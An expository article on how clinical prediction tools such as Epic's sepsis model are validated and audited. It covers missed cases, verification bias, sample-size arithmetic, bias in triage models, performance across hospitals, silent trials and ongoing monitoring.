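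*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a University of Michigan team's test of Epic Systems' sepsis model on the university's own patients. At the time, more than half of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's electronic record software, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted the sepsis model, which gave each inpatient a new score every 15 minutes. The team reviewed 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and found sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

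The team counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert, which was within the range Epic recommended. These are the results, with the remaining cells worked out from the published totals:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while alerting on 18% of all stays. It caught 33% of the cases, whereas random alerts at the same rate would have caught 18%. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

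Most of the correct alerts would also have made little difference, because staff gave timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients. The other 183 were 7% of everyone with sepsis.

The negative predictive value hid all this, as it did in the clinic with 1,000 patients. It was 94.6%, but 93.4% of all stays were free of sepsis, so the absence of an alert lowered a patient's chance of sepsis only from 6.6% to 5.4%. Later studies of the model have also found a high negative predictive value alongside low sensitivity. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported a negative predictive value of 97.7% and a sensitivity of 14.7%.

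### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes at length in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the set-up was hypothetical because hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. It also objected to the threshold, saying it suited a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients but was too low for ward doctors and nurses. It said the model would probably have caught the 183 patients, whom staff might have missed. A longer version of the statement at TechTarget adds that the model can identify sepsis up to four hours before clinicians do, and that customers can see the full formula.

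A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would have missed at least the same 1,709 patients and probably more. The 183 patients are a better argument for the tool. Finding each of them would have taken about 38 alerts, which a hospital might well accept for a disease as deadly as sepsis if its staff would still respond properly to the 38th alert.

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions a study of 11,500 patients that associated Epic's system with a 4 percent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A hospital could see such a benefit from the cases the model catches and still not know how many it misses.

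### Two definitions of sepsis

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each side decided who had sepsis and when it began. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients whose hospitals billed for sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened.

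Karandeep Singh, who led the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. "However, we know that clinicians miss sepsis," he added.

If the label means "a doctor noticed", a patient nobody noticed is recorded as healthy, and a model that also misses her is credited with a true negative. Clinicians' suspicions can also enter the model's inputs through the tests they order. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that, in a later study, the model did no better than chance before treatment or testing had begun. A hospital can't measure misses with a label that depends on someone having caught them, but the Michigan team found 1,709 misses in ordinary records by applying the same definition to every stay.

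### Why misses stay hidden

Few hospitals check everyone in this way. They test the patients a tool flags and send most of the others home, so they find a larger share of the illness among flagged patients than among the rest. This makes the tool seem to catch more of the ill patients than it does, an error called verification bias. Suppose the clinic with 1,000 patients gives a full assessment to all 150 flagged people but to only 85 of the 850 unflagged ones. It would find all 60 ill people among the flagged but only about 4 of the 40 among the unflagged. It would then conclude that its tool catches 60 of 64 ill people, or 94%, when the true figure is 60%.

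*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through a standard correction using a cancer scan as the example. Of 500 people, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 people with normal scans and find 5. Going by the biopsies alone, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, cancer is as common in those who weren't biopsied as in those who were. That makes about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the sensitivity falls to 57%.

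Cronin and Vickers then show how fragile the corrected figure is by changing only the number of cancers found in those 40 biopsies:

| Cancers found in 40 people with normal scans | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

One real example is a study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer. It reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because none of the women with a negative swab who had the full examination was ill. If one of them had been ill, the figure would have been 70%.

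The correction also assumes that cancer is as common in the 360 people who weren't biopsied as in the 40 who were. This is doubtful, because doctors usually biopsy the people with normal scans who worry them. The rate of 5 in 40 is therefore probably too high for the other 360.

A deployed tool can look worse than it is. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated an alert that advises doctors against lab tests with predictable results. When doctors follow the advice, the easy cases never get a result, so the hospital can judge the model only on the hard ones. The apparent AUROC fell by up to 20% although the model hadn't changed, a drop that could lead a hospital to withdraw a good tool. To correct the estimate, they withheld a small share of the alerts at random, 5% in one simulation, and counted each of those cases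 20 times. This recovered the true AUROC because the hospital knew how likely each case was to be observed.

Few hospitals would withhold sepsis alerts at random, but they can get the same kind of information by testing randomly chosen unflagged patients, which gives some people extra care without withholding care from anyone.

### How to audit the unflagged patients

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, give the statistics for an audit of this kind. (This is a team at Duke University, not the SIGMA team.) They review every flagged patient and a random sample of the rest. A full audit of a triage tool could go like this:

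1. List every patient the tool assessed in a fixed period and did not flag, including anyone it could not score because data were missing, and draw a random sample.
2. Have clinicians who don't know the tool's answer diagnose each sampled patient, by the same method as for flagged patients.
3. Search later admissions and deaths for all the unflagged patients, whether or not they are in the sample.
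4. Scale up the missed cases in the sample to the whole unflagged group.
5. Sort each missed case by its cause and by how ill the patient was.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department* (Nguyen, Mwakalindile and colleagues, 2014) reports an audit of an alert at a hospital in Alabama. Reviewers checked all 795 patients with an alert, of whom 355 had sepsis, and 300 randomly chosen patients without one, of whom none did. But the alert fired when a patient had two signs of inflammation plus low blood pressure or raised lactate, and the reviewers defined sepsis as a serious infection plus those same findings. Hardly any patient without an alert could have met that definition unless the software had failed to read the record. The reviewers also knew which patients had triggered an alert, and they ignored what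 happened after the emergency visit, although 17 of the 300 were admitted.

A hospital sometimes can't give every patient the same reference test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had an angiogram, the invasive reference test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. Follow-up is often the only ethical choice for patients with normal scans, but it will miss some clots and make the scan look more accurate than it is.

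Searching later records takes little work because it needs no examinations, and it can find the rare disasters that a sample would probably leave out. But it can miss patients who die at home or go to a different hospital, and Corbin and colleagues note that a hospital may never learn of a death without an outside source such as the social security death index. Staff can review everyone the search finds and then draw the random sample from the remaining patients.

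### The arithmetic of an audit

Suppose the clinic samples 300 of its 850 unflagged patients. Since 40 of the 850 are ill, the sample should contain about 14 ill patients. Each sampled patient represents 850/300 ≈ 2.83 people, so the clinic estimates 14 × 2.83 ≈ 40 missed cases. It flagged 60 ill patients, so its estimated sensitivity is 60/(60 + 40), or 60%.

The uncertainty depends mostly on the number of missed cases in the sample. If the sample takes a share $f$ of the unflagged patients and contains $c$ missed cases, the formulas of Tang, Blasingame and colleagues reduce to roughly

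$$\text{SE}(\text{Se}) \approx \text{Se}\,(1-\text{Se})\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{c}}$$

With 14 missed cases, the standard error is about 5 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 50% to 70%. With 100 reviews and 5 missed cases, the interval would run from 39% to 76%. A manager who read 20 random charts would find no missed cases 38% of the time.

If the clinic reviewed 300 people and found nobody ill, it could still put a ceiling on the misses. With $K$ ill people among 850, the chance that a random 300 includes none of them is

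$$\binom{850-K}{300} \Big/ \binom{850}{300}$$

This probability is 3.0% when $K$ is 8 and 1.9% when $K$ is 9. If we rule out values of $K$ for which it is below 2.5%, the clinic has at most 8 missed cases, just under 1% of its unflagged patients. The tool's sensitivity would then be at least 60/68, or 88%.

The same audit result means less in a bigger hospital. The Alabama hospital also found no sepsis among the 300 patients it audited, but more than 18,000 of its patients had no alert. The audit was consistent with up to 1.2% of them having sepsis, which would be more than 200 missed patients compared with the 355 it had caught. Even if the reference diagnosis had been sound, the sensitivity could have been as low as 62%.

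Reviewing 300 charts can still reveal a bad tool. In the Michigan data, a random 300 of the 31,484 stays without an alert would have included about 16 with sepsis. Combined with the 843 correct alerts, that rate gives an estimated sensitivity of 33% (interval about 24% to 45%). Any hospital using the model could have reviewed a few hundred charts, checked its alerts, and learned that the model was missing more than half of its sepsis cases.

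Published test sets often include too few ill people to measure sensitivity precisely. SIGMA, the depression model by Tang and colleagues, detected 11 of the 21 people who had reached the questionnaire's cut-off, a sensitivity of 52%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 74%. To estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 percentage points, a study needs about 92 ill people, and to within 5 points, about 370.

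Tang, Blasingame and colleagues' method also lets a hospital use a pilot sample to decide whether to concentrate the remaining reviews where missed cases seem most common. In their simulations, this helped when missed cases clustered at certain levels of predicted risk but made little difference otherwise. For the PHQ-9 at a cut-off of 10, it would mean splitting the reviews about equally between people who scored 0 to 4 and people who scored 5 to 9, instead of roughly two to one. Based on the clinic's figures, this would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about a tenth.

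All of these intervals assume that the review is always right, as Tang, Blasingame and colleagues state. Chart review is probably close to that for breast cancer recurrence, their example. But depression that nobody asked about won't be in a chart, so the clinic would have to interview its 300 people, and those who decline may well be more ill than those who agree.

### Sorting the misses

A count of missed cases doesn't tell a hospital what to change. For that it has to look at each case:

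| Cause | What the reviewers find | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A score just below the line | A lower line, with more false alarms |
| Missing data | A vital sign or lab result that nobody entered, or entered too late | Refusing to clear patients with gaps in the record |
| Wrong label | The reference diagnosis was mistaken | Correcting it, and checking the training labels for the same mistake |
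| Unusual presentation | Complete data and a score far below the line | A second route to care, and more such patients in training |
| Compressed scores | Severely ill people with middling scores | Recalibration or a different training objective |

One patient can fit several rows of the table. Compression probably caused SIGMA to miss three people with questionnaire totals of 16 to 19, but an unusual interview could have had the same effect.

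*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (2025) describes a review of 22 biopsy slides that a model had classified as benign although they contained cancer. A pathologist re-read them without knowing the earlier results and would have ordered further staining for 20. In 18, the suspicious areas looked low-grade, with at most a trace of the mildest kind of cancer. Three were high-grade cancers with an unusual appearance. The model's attention maps highlighted the suspicious areas on these slides even though it classified them as benign, so a lower threshold might have caught some of them.

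The three high-grade cancers are 14% of the misses but probably account for most of the harm. An audit gives a poor estimate of how many severely ill patients were missed. If 2 of the 14 missed patients in the clinic's audit were severely ill, the estimate for the whole unflagged group would be about 6, but the real number could be anywhere from 2 to about 17.

### Who gets missed

Human triage provides a baseline for judging AI tools. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes a 2023 audit of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments, which compared the urgency level staff gave each patient on arrival with the care the patient went on to receive. Staff rated 3.3% of patients as less urgent than they were. That figure is small mainly because most patients weren't in danger. Of the patients who needed a life-saving intervention, staff put only about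 two-thirds in the most urgent level. They underrated Black patients about 19% more often than white patients, and people who had recently been in intensive care 37% more often than others. Because the audit judged need by the care patients received, it would miss those whom staff underrated on arrival and then undertreated.

The way staff write about patients can influence a model in similar ways. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center tested this in an experiment published in October 2026. They paired emergency patients who had looked equally ill on arrival. In each pair, only one patient later deteriorated. The researchers asked three open language models which patient should come first. With plain clinical information, all three chose the right patient well above chance. The researchers then added a detail to the summary of the patient who later deteriorated and counted how often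 each model changed its choice.

Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports on 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail about patients. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department moved the choice away from the right patient in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording moved the choice away from the right patient more often than neutral wording, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent effect.

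Some of the wording effect may come from medical facts rather than stigma. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) gives as one pair "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Those two patients differ medically, but it is hard to see why using heroin that day should make a patient less urgent. The experiment used pairs, not a full waiting room, and its results varied a lot by model, so 9.4% is not an estimate of the share of frequent visitors a live system would miss. A hospital can run the same test on its own past patients before it switches a tool on, without waiting for an audit. Staff also tend to take frequent visitors and patients who use drugs less seriously, so ordinary care is less likely to reveal the tool's mistakes about them.

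Other patients get too low a score because their illness looks like something milder. Peysakhovich, Caruana and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Diagnosis Uncertain Models for Medical Risk Prediction*, point out that a model which doesn't know the diagnosis has to average over the possible ones. With $x$ for the patient's data, $d$ for a diagnosis and $y = 1$ for death,

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sum_d P(y=1 \mid x, d)\,P(d \mid x)$$

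Suppose that 95% of patients with certain vital signs and lab results have an infection that kills 2% of them, and 5% have one that kills 40%. The model gives each of them a risk of 3.9%, so a clinic that acts only on risks of 5% or more will send them all home, including those with a 40% risk.

Peysakhovich and colleagues propose training one model to predict the diagnosis and another to predict the risk for each diagnosis. The software then reports the average risk and a pessimistic estimate, the 90th percentile across the likely diagnoses. For one patient with sepsis, the average was 45% and the 90th percentile was 72%, because the data fitted both *E. coli* and a more dangerous bacterium. But the 90th percentile can leave out the rarest diagnoses. In the example with two infections, it is still 2%, because the dangerous infection has only a 5% probability. To catch such cases, a clinic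 would need the software to report the risk for the worst diagnosis above some small probability, and would have to accept the extra alarms.

A random audit is also a poor way to find such patients. If 1 in 500 unflagged patients at a large hospital has a particular dangerous illness, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of including none of them. Searching later deaths and admissions is much more likely to find them.

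### What would settle it

Analysts could settle part of the Epic dispute with existing records. They could apply both definitions of sepsis to the same hospital stays and look at the patients who met the Michigan criteria but not Epic's. If these patients died or went to intensive care about as often as the other sepsis patients, Epic's definition left out real illness, and the 1,709 misses were as serious as they appear. If most recovered without treatment, the Michigan criteria counted many people who never needed an alert.

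For other tools, the evidence has to come from new studies. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) call for prospective validation at several hospitals and checks of calibration and fairness in subgroups before AI triage becomes routine. Such a study would also need a random sample of unflagged patients. For a tool like the clinic's, measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points at a large hospital would take about 1,800 unflagged patients, plus nearly as many for each subgroup that needs its own estimate.

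The sceptic's objection should be tested further by giving some of the sampled patients both a chart review and a fresh examination by a clinician who hasn't seen the chart or the tool's output. If the review and the examination nearly always agree, hospitals can audit their tools cheaply from records. If the examinations keep finding illness missing from the charts, sensitivities calculated from records are probably too high, and hospitals will have to examine some of the patients their tools clear.

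## Whether performance carries over to other hospitals and lasts

An audit measures how a tool performed on one hospital's patients over one period. The second dispute is whether the calibration, thresholds and error limits from that audit still hold at another hospital, or at the same one two years later. Vendors argue that a company can validate a model across many hospitals and let each customer tune it. Critics want every hospital to test the model on its own patients before anyone acts on its scores, and to keep testing afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from sepsis and deterioration models, because hundreds of hospitals use the same few products.

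### Epic's tools across many hospitals

In the widest survey, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), researchers at Northwell Health pooled 22 studies covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The average AUROC was 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model and 0.79 for its Deterioration Index, which warns of death or unplanned transfer to intensive care, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The averages were lower than Epic's own figures, and for the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models they were below the lower end of Epic's confidence interval.

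Epic replied that most of these studies had tested first-generation models. Customers can now tune the sepsis model to their own patients, and Epic cited a validation of this version at four health systems.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions of the model on the same 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays. The second version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. But this helps only hospitals that have switched. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

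The second version also behaved differently from place to place, although all four systems had tuned it on their own past patients. These are its results at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
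| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A threshold score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to one of 37 at Emory. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more patients than it expected. Catching 60% of cases meant about 160 false alarms per 1,000 patients at Michigan, compared with about 40 at MetroHealth.

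Even Michigan's 60% sensitivity is a favorable figure, because the team left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count. Epic advises against relying on scores in that hour until the lab has returned one. If we count these patients as uncaught, sensitivity falls to 42%. Some of them may have been obviously ill on arrival, in which case an alert would have added little.

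Epic lets each customer choose the threshold, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review. But a hospital needs data on its own patients to choose well, and the critics are mostly asking for that data to be collected.

Rankings of competing tools can also differ between studies. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic deterioration index falls short* describes a comparison in which eCARTv5, a machine-learning model, had an AUROC of 0.895 and the National Early Warning Score, an established points score, had 0.831, both ahead of Epic's index. But in a study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Epic's index beat the National Early Warning Score.

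### Why a model does better in some places

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023) examined why the performance of Epic's sepsis model varied between nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients.

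Part of the effect arises because AUROC depends on how much patients' risks differ. Suppose a model correctly gives half the patients in an emergency department a 1% risk of sepsis and the other half 19%. Its AUROC is 0.75. In intensive care, the same model correctly gives half the patients a 15% risk and the other half 25%, and its AUROC falls to 0.58. So a lower AUROC among sicker patients doesn't prove that a model's probabilities have become wrong, though the model is less useful for choosing between those patients.

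Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found this pattern inside one health system, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the second version of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Over whole visits, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for most sepsis cases. The overall figure is higher in large part because it includes 135,163 people who went home from the emergency department, of whom only 0.3% had sepsis.

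The best evidence that models can carry over to other hospitals comes from *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), which tested Duke Health's Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, so a model from a university hospital clearly kept its ability to rank patients in community emergency departments. But Epic's model does best in emergency departments, so the result doesn't show that Sepsis Watch would do as well on wards. We also can't tell from the AUROCs whether one threshold would have suited all four sites.

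The signs of sepsis vary between departments. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, a study of a single hospital, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Only lactate had a significant link in all nine services. Some of the gap may come from patient numbers, since a difference must be larger to reach significance in a service with fewer patients. Simple points scores ranked patients less well in services where the variables they use had no significant link with sepsis, while the rankings from machine-learning models worsened less.

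A model's measured performance can change with the definition of the outcome, even when the patients are the same. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions of sepsis to the same encounters. The model's AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the research definition it was trained to predict. It was 0.94 under a definition adapted from Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. That range is almost as wide as the one across Wong and colleagues' four health systems.

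Measured performance also depends on whether a study evaluates whole hospital visits or individual scores. The AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 are for whole visits. When Wong and colleagues evaluated each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the range fell to 0.75 to 0.86, and staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. A vendor and a hospital can therefore correctly publish quite different figures for the same model.

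Models can also fail more simply, because records and equipment differ between hospitals. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease on 400 patients from a hospital in India, 62.5% of whom had it. All five had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on the test patients, which suggests the task was too easy. Eniolade then applied them to 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23.7% of whom had the disease. The Boston records lacked 7 of the 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled them in with typical Indian values. The AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58.

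Conformal prediction, which should have limited errors to 10%, also failed. The prediction set contained the right answer for only 21% to 25% of the Boston patients. One model gave a single answer for each of the 97 patients, so it never passed a case to a person. It was right for 23.7% of them, exactly the same as if it had called everyone ill. Eniolade calls this a stress test, and 97 patients from a demonstration data set can't show how often real deployments fail this badly.

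### How a model goes out of date

A model can become inaccurate as treatments change. If better sepsis care halved every patient's odds of dying, a model trained on earlier patients would still give a 20% risk to someone whose risk had fallen to 11%. A hospital could correct this by shifting the model's intercept. If the new treatment helps only patients with one kind of infection, the ranking of patients by risk changes too, and the model needs retraining.

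Dutta and colleagues found no decline in performance over the 24 weeks of their study, which began more than nine months after the last patient in the training data. This is encouraging, but 24 weeks is short, and a slow decline could be hard to see in their weekly checks. With about 240 sepsis cases a week, an AUROC near 0.89 has a margin of error of about 0.03 either way.

An alert that works can also make the tool look less accurate in the records. Suppose that 100 of the clinic's 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and the tool flags 60 of them and 90 other patients. If staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of the 60 cases, the records show 30 correct alerts and 120 false alarms. Alerts can also make the tool look more accurate than it is. Some definitions count a patient as septic partly because staff ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an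 alert may prompt those orders. If staff respond to 20 of the false alarms in this way, and those patients have failing organs for some other reason, the records count them as septic and the alerts as correct.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Early treatment prevents 30 cases | Alerts add 20 recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sepsis cases | 100 | 70 | 120 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60% | 43% | 67% |
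| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 53% |

The model is the same in all three columns. Retraining it on the records in the second column would make it treat the warning signs as fairly harmless. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, which introduced Duke's Sepsis Watch, warned about such feedback loops and described how to retrain around them as an open research problem.

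Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated their accuracy figures, because staff could see the alerts throughout the study. They found that the sepsis rate didn't change after the new version arrived, and all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one. The steady rate is only partly reassuring, since prevented cases and added cases can cancel out.

Extra diagnoses can also make death rates look better. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared two children's emergency departments before and after they introduced an alert. The death rate among sepsis patients fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a change that was not statistically significant. But the departments also recorded sepsis in a larger share of visits, up from 0.28% to 0.34%. Deaths among sepsis patients per 10,000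 emergency visits changed little, from 1.7 to 1.6.

The same study also contains a good argument for the vendors, because a tool can fall short of its published accuracy and still be worth having, especially if the alternative is no screening. The model performed worse than its vendor had reported, yet the average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, and children received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that an earlier study at MetroHealth also linked Epic's alerts to faster antibiotics and better outcomes.

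### Testing a model before anyone sees its scores

Before testing a model, a hospital can check whether the vendor's evidence applies to its patients and setting. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 questions for judging an evaluation study's participants and data, predictors, outcome and analysis. The tool separates risk of bias (the chance that a study's methods distorted the reported performance) from applicability (whether the study concerns the patients and setting the reader cares about). A study of emergency departments may have a low risk of bias but apply poorly to an intensive care unit.

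Riley and colleagues make a similar distinction in their guide to external validation. A test on patients like those in the training data shows that a result is reproducible, but only a test in a different setting shows that the model is transportable. They expect some miscalibration in any external test. In their example, researchers trained a model to predict death after a heart attack using 2,188 patients in the western United States, then tested it on 38,642 others from the same large study. It predicted the total number of deaths almost perfectly, but its calibration slope was 0.72, and it overestimated risk for patients whose predicted risk was above about 20%.

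The best local test is a silent trial, in which the model scores current patients but nobody treating them sees the scores. Dutta and colleagues ran one before deciding whether to use Epic's second version at Mass General Brigham. A hospital could follow much the same steps:

1. Match each input to the local record and check that it exists at the moment the model needs it. Then check a sample by hand. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 patient records to confirm that their software was extracting the data and identifying sepsis correctly.
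2. Tune the model on past patients, then freeze it. The Massachusetts team used about 250,000 encounters from January to May 2023.
3. Score new patients silently. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult in the hospitals every 15 minutes.
4. Wait for enough cases.
5. Compare possible thresholds in each department, counting missed cases and alerts.
6. Write down the results as a baseline, along with the changes that would lead to recalibration or shutdown.

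The number of cases sets the length of the trial. For a rare condition, the 95% margin of error on the ratio of observed to expected cases is roughly

$$\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{E}}$$

where $E$ is the number of cases. With 100 cases the margin is about 20%, and with 400 it is about 10%. A hospital that sees 1,000 patients a month, 3% of whom develop sepsis, would need more than three months to reach 100 cases and more than a year to reach 400.

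The Massachusetts trial revealed several problems before any alert reached a doctor. At a cut-off of 9, the model detected 82% of sepsis cases, as defined by Sepsis-3, but flagged 21% of all encounters, and fewer than one in eight flags were correct. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the cut-off that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 18, which still flagged 36% of them. No cut-off gave a positive predictive value above 50%.

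The team could also check whether the model warned of sepsis before staff suspected it. Performance changed little when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to alerts, and it is hard to run once hospitals rely on them. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions silently, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care.

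### What to check each month, and who can switch the model off

Once the alerts are live, some checks need no diagnoses and so give the earliest warning. A monthly schedule might look like this:

| Check | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with missing inputs or no score | A jump, for example after a change of lab or software | Repair the data feed, and screen affected patients by hand |
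| Alerts per 100 patients, and the spread of scores | Values outside the range in the silent trial | Find the cause before touching the threshold |
| Missed cases in a random sample of unflagged patients | Sensitivity below the agreed minimum | Lower the threshold, or suspend the model |
| Observed-to-expected ratio over the past year | An error large enough to change decisions | Recalibrate |
| Share of alerts on which staff act | A steady fall | Ask staff why, and review the alerts they ignored |

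AUROC isn't on the list because a single month has too few cases to estimate it precisely. With 20 sepsis cases in a month, the estimate of a true AUROC of 0.89 has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, so a hospital couldn't tell a real fall to 0.82 from chance variation. A small hospital would have to pool its results over a year or with similar hospitals.

A readiness checklist gives a governance committee firm numbers, but they can mislead. Eniolade's checklist has eight criteria, each worth up to two points, including an AUROC of at least 0.85 on outside patients, a calibration error of at most 0.10 and 90% conformal coverage. The five kidney models scored 2 to 4 points out of 16, and none passed. By the published thresholds, every model got two points for having public code, and four got two more for usually giving a single answer. The fifth had the best AUROC and the smallest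 calibration error on the Boston patients, but it came last because it gave no answer for about half of them, even though an abstaining model should show that kind of caution.

The calibration limit is also too loose for rare conditions. A model that gave every patient a 12% risk of sepsis, when only 3% develop it, would have a calibration error of 0.09 and pass. But Epic's second version would fail the AUROC limit at Michigan, whether or not it improves care there.

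Kelly, in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026), puts more weight on who has to act. He proposes a professional agreement, not a legal contract, in which developers explicitly promise users that the model's probabilities will be reliable, that it will work for specified patient groups, and that it will signal when a case is unfamiliar. The vendor or developer produces the evidence, and the hospital's governance body and a clinical safety officer verify it. If a promise is broken, the responses Kelly lists range from recalibration or retraining to excluding a patient group or suspending the model.

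The proposal's strength is that everyone knows in advance who must respond. But its checks happen only once a year or after a change in the model or the patients, so a data feed could stay broken for months if nobody noticed. Kelly leaves the limits to each hospital and suggests that a statistically significant rise in calibration error could count as a breach. Significance depends partly on the number of patients, so this rule would flag trivial rises in a huge hospital system and might miss dangerous ones in a small hospital. A better test would be whether the error is large enough to change which patients get treatment.

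One of his measures of uncertainty, the negative log-likelihood, also depends on the patient's actual outcome, so a hospital can use it to review past cases but not to decide whether to trust a new prediction.

Somebody also needs the authority to turn the model off at short notice, and the hospital needs a fallback, such as a points score that nurses can calculate. Without a fallback, a committee that sees the warning signs may still keep a failing model running because the wards rely on it.

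### What would settle it

Epic said the meta-analysis's main conclusion, that these tools benefit from local validation and customisation, matches its own guidance to customers. The two sides still disagree about whether tuning a tool by the vendor's method makes an independent local test unnecessary, and about how long a single test stays valid.

Wong and colleagues don't know how the second version performs untuned, because all four health systems tuned it first. A more informative study would recruit hospitals of many kinds, including small ones, and silently run three frozen copies of the model at each: the vendor's original, one with its probabilities recalibrated to local patients, and one fully tuned. Every hospital would use the same definition of sepsis and follow the copies for two or three years. If the tuned copy stayed close to its promised sensitivity and alert rate almost everywhere,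 the vendors would be right that hospitals don't each need a full trial. The critics would be right if thresholds still varied as widely as 14 to 37, or if performance declined after a year.

The study would matter most to small hospitals. A hospital with 50 sepsis cases a year needs two years to collect 100, so it can't realistically do what the critics ask on its own. If the recalibrated copy did nearly as well as the fully tuned one, it could manage with much less data, perhaps pooled with its neighbours'.

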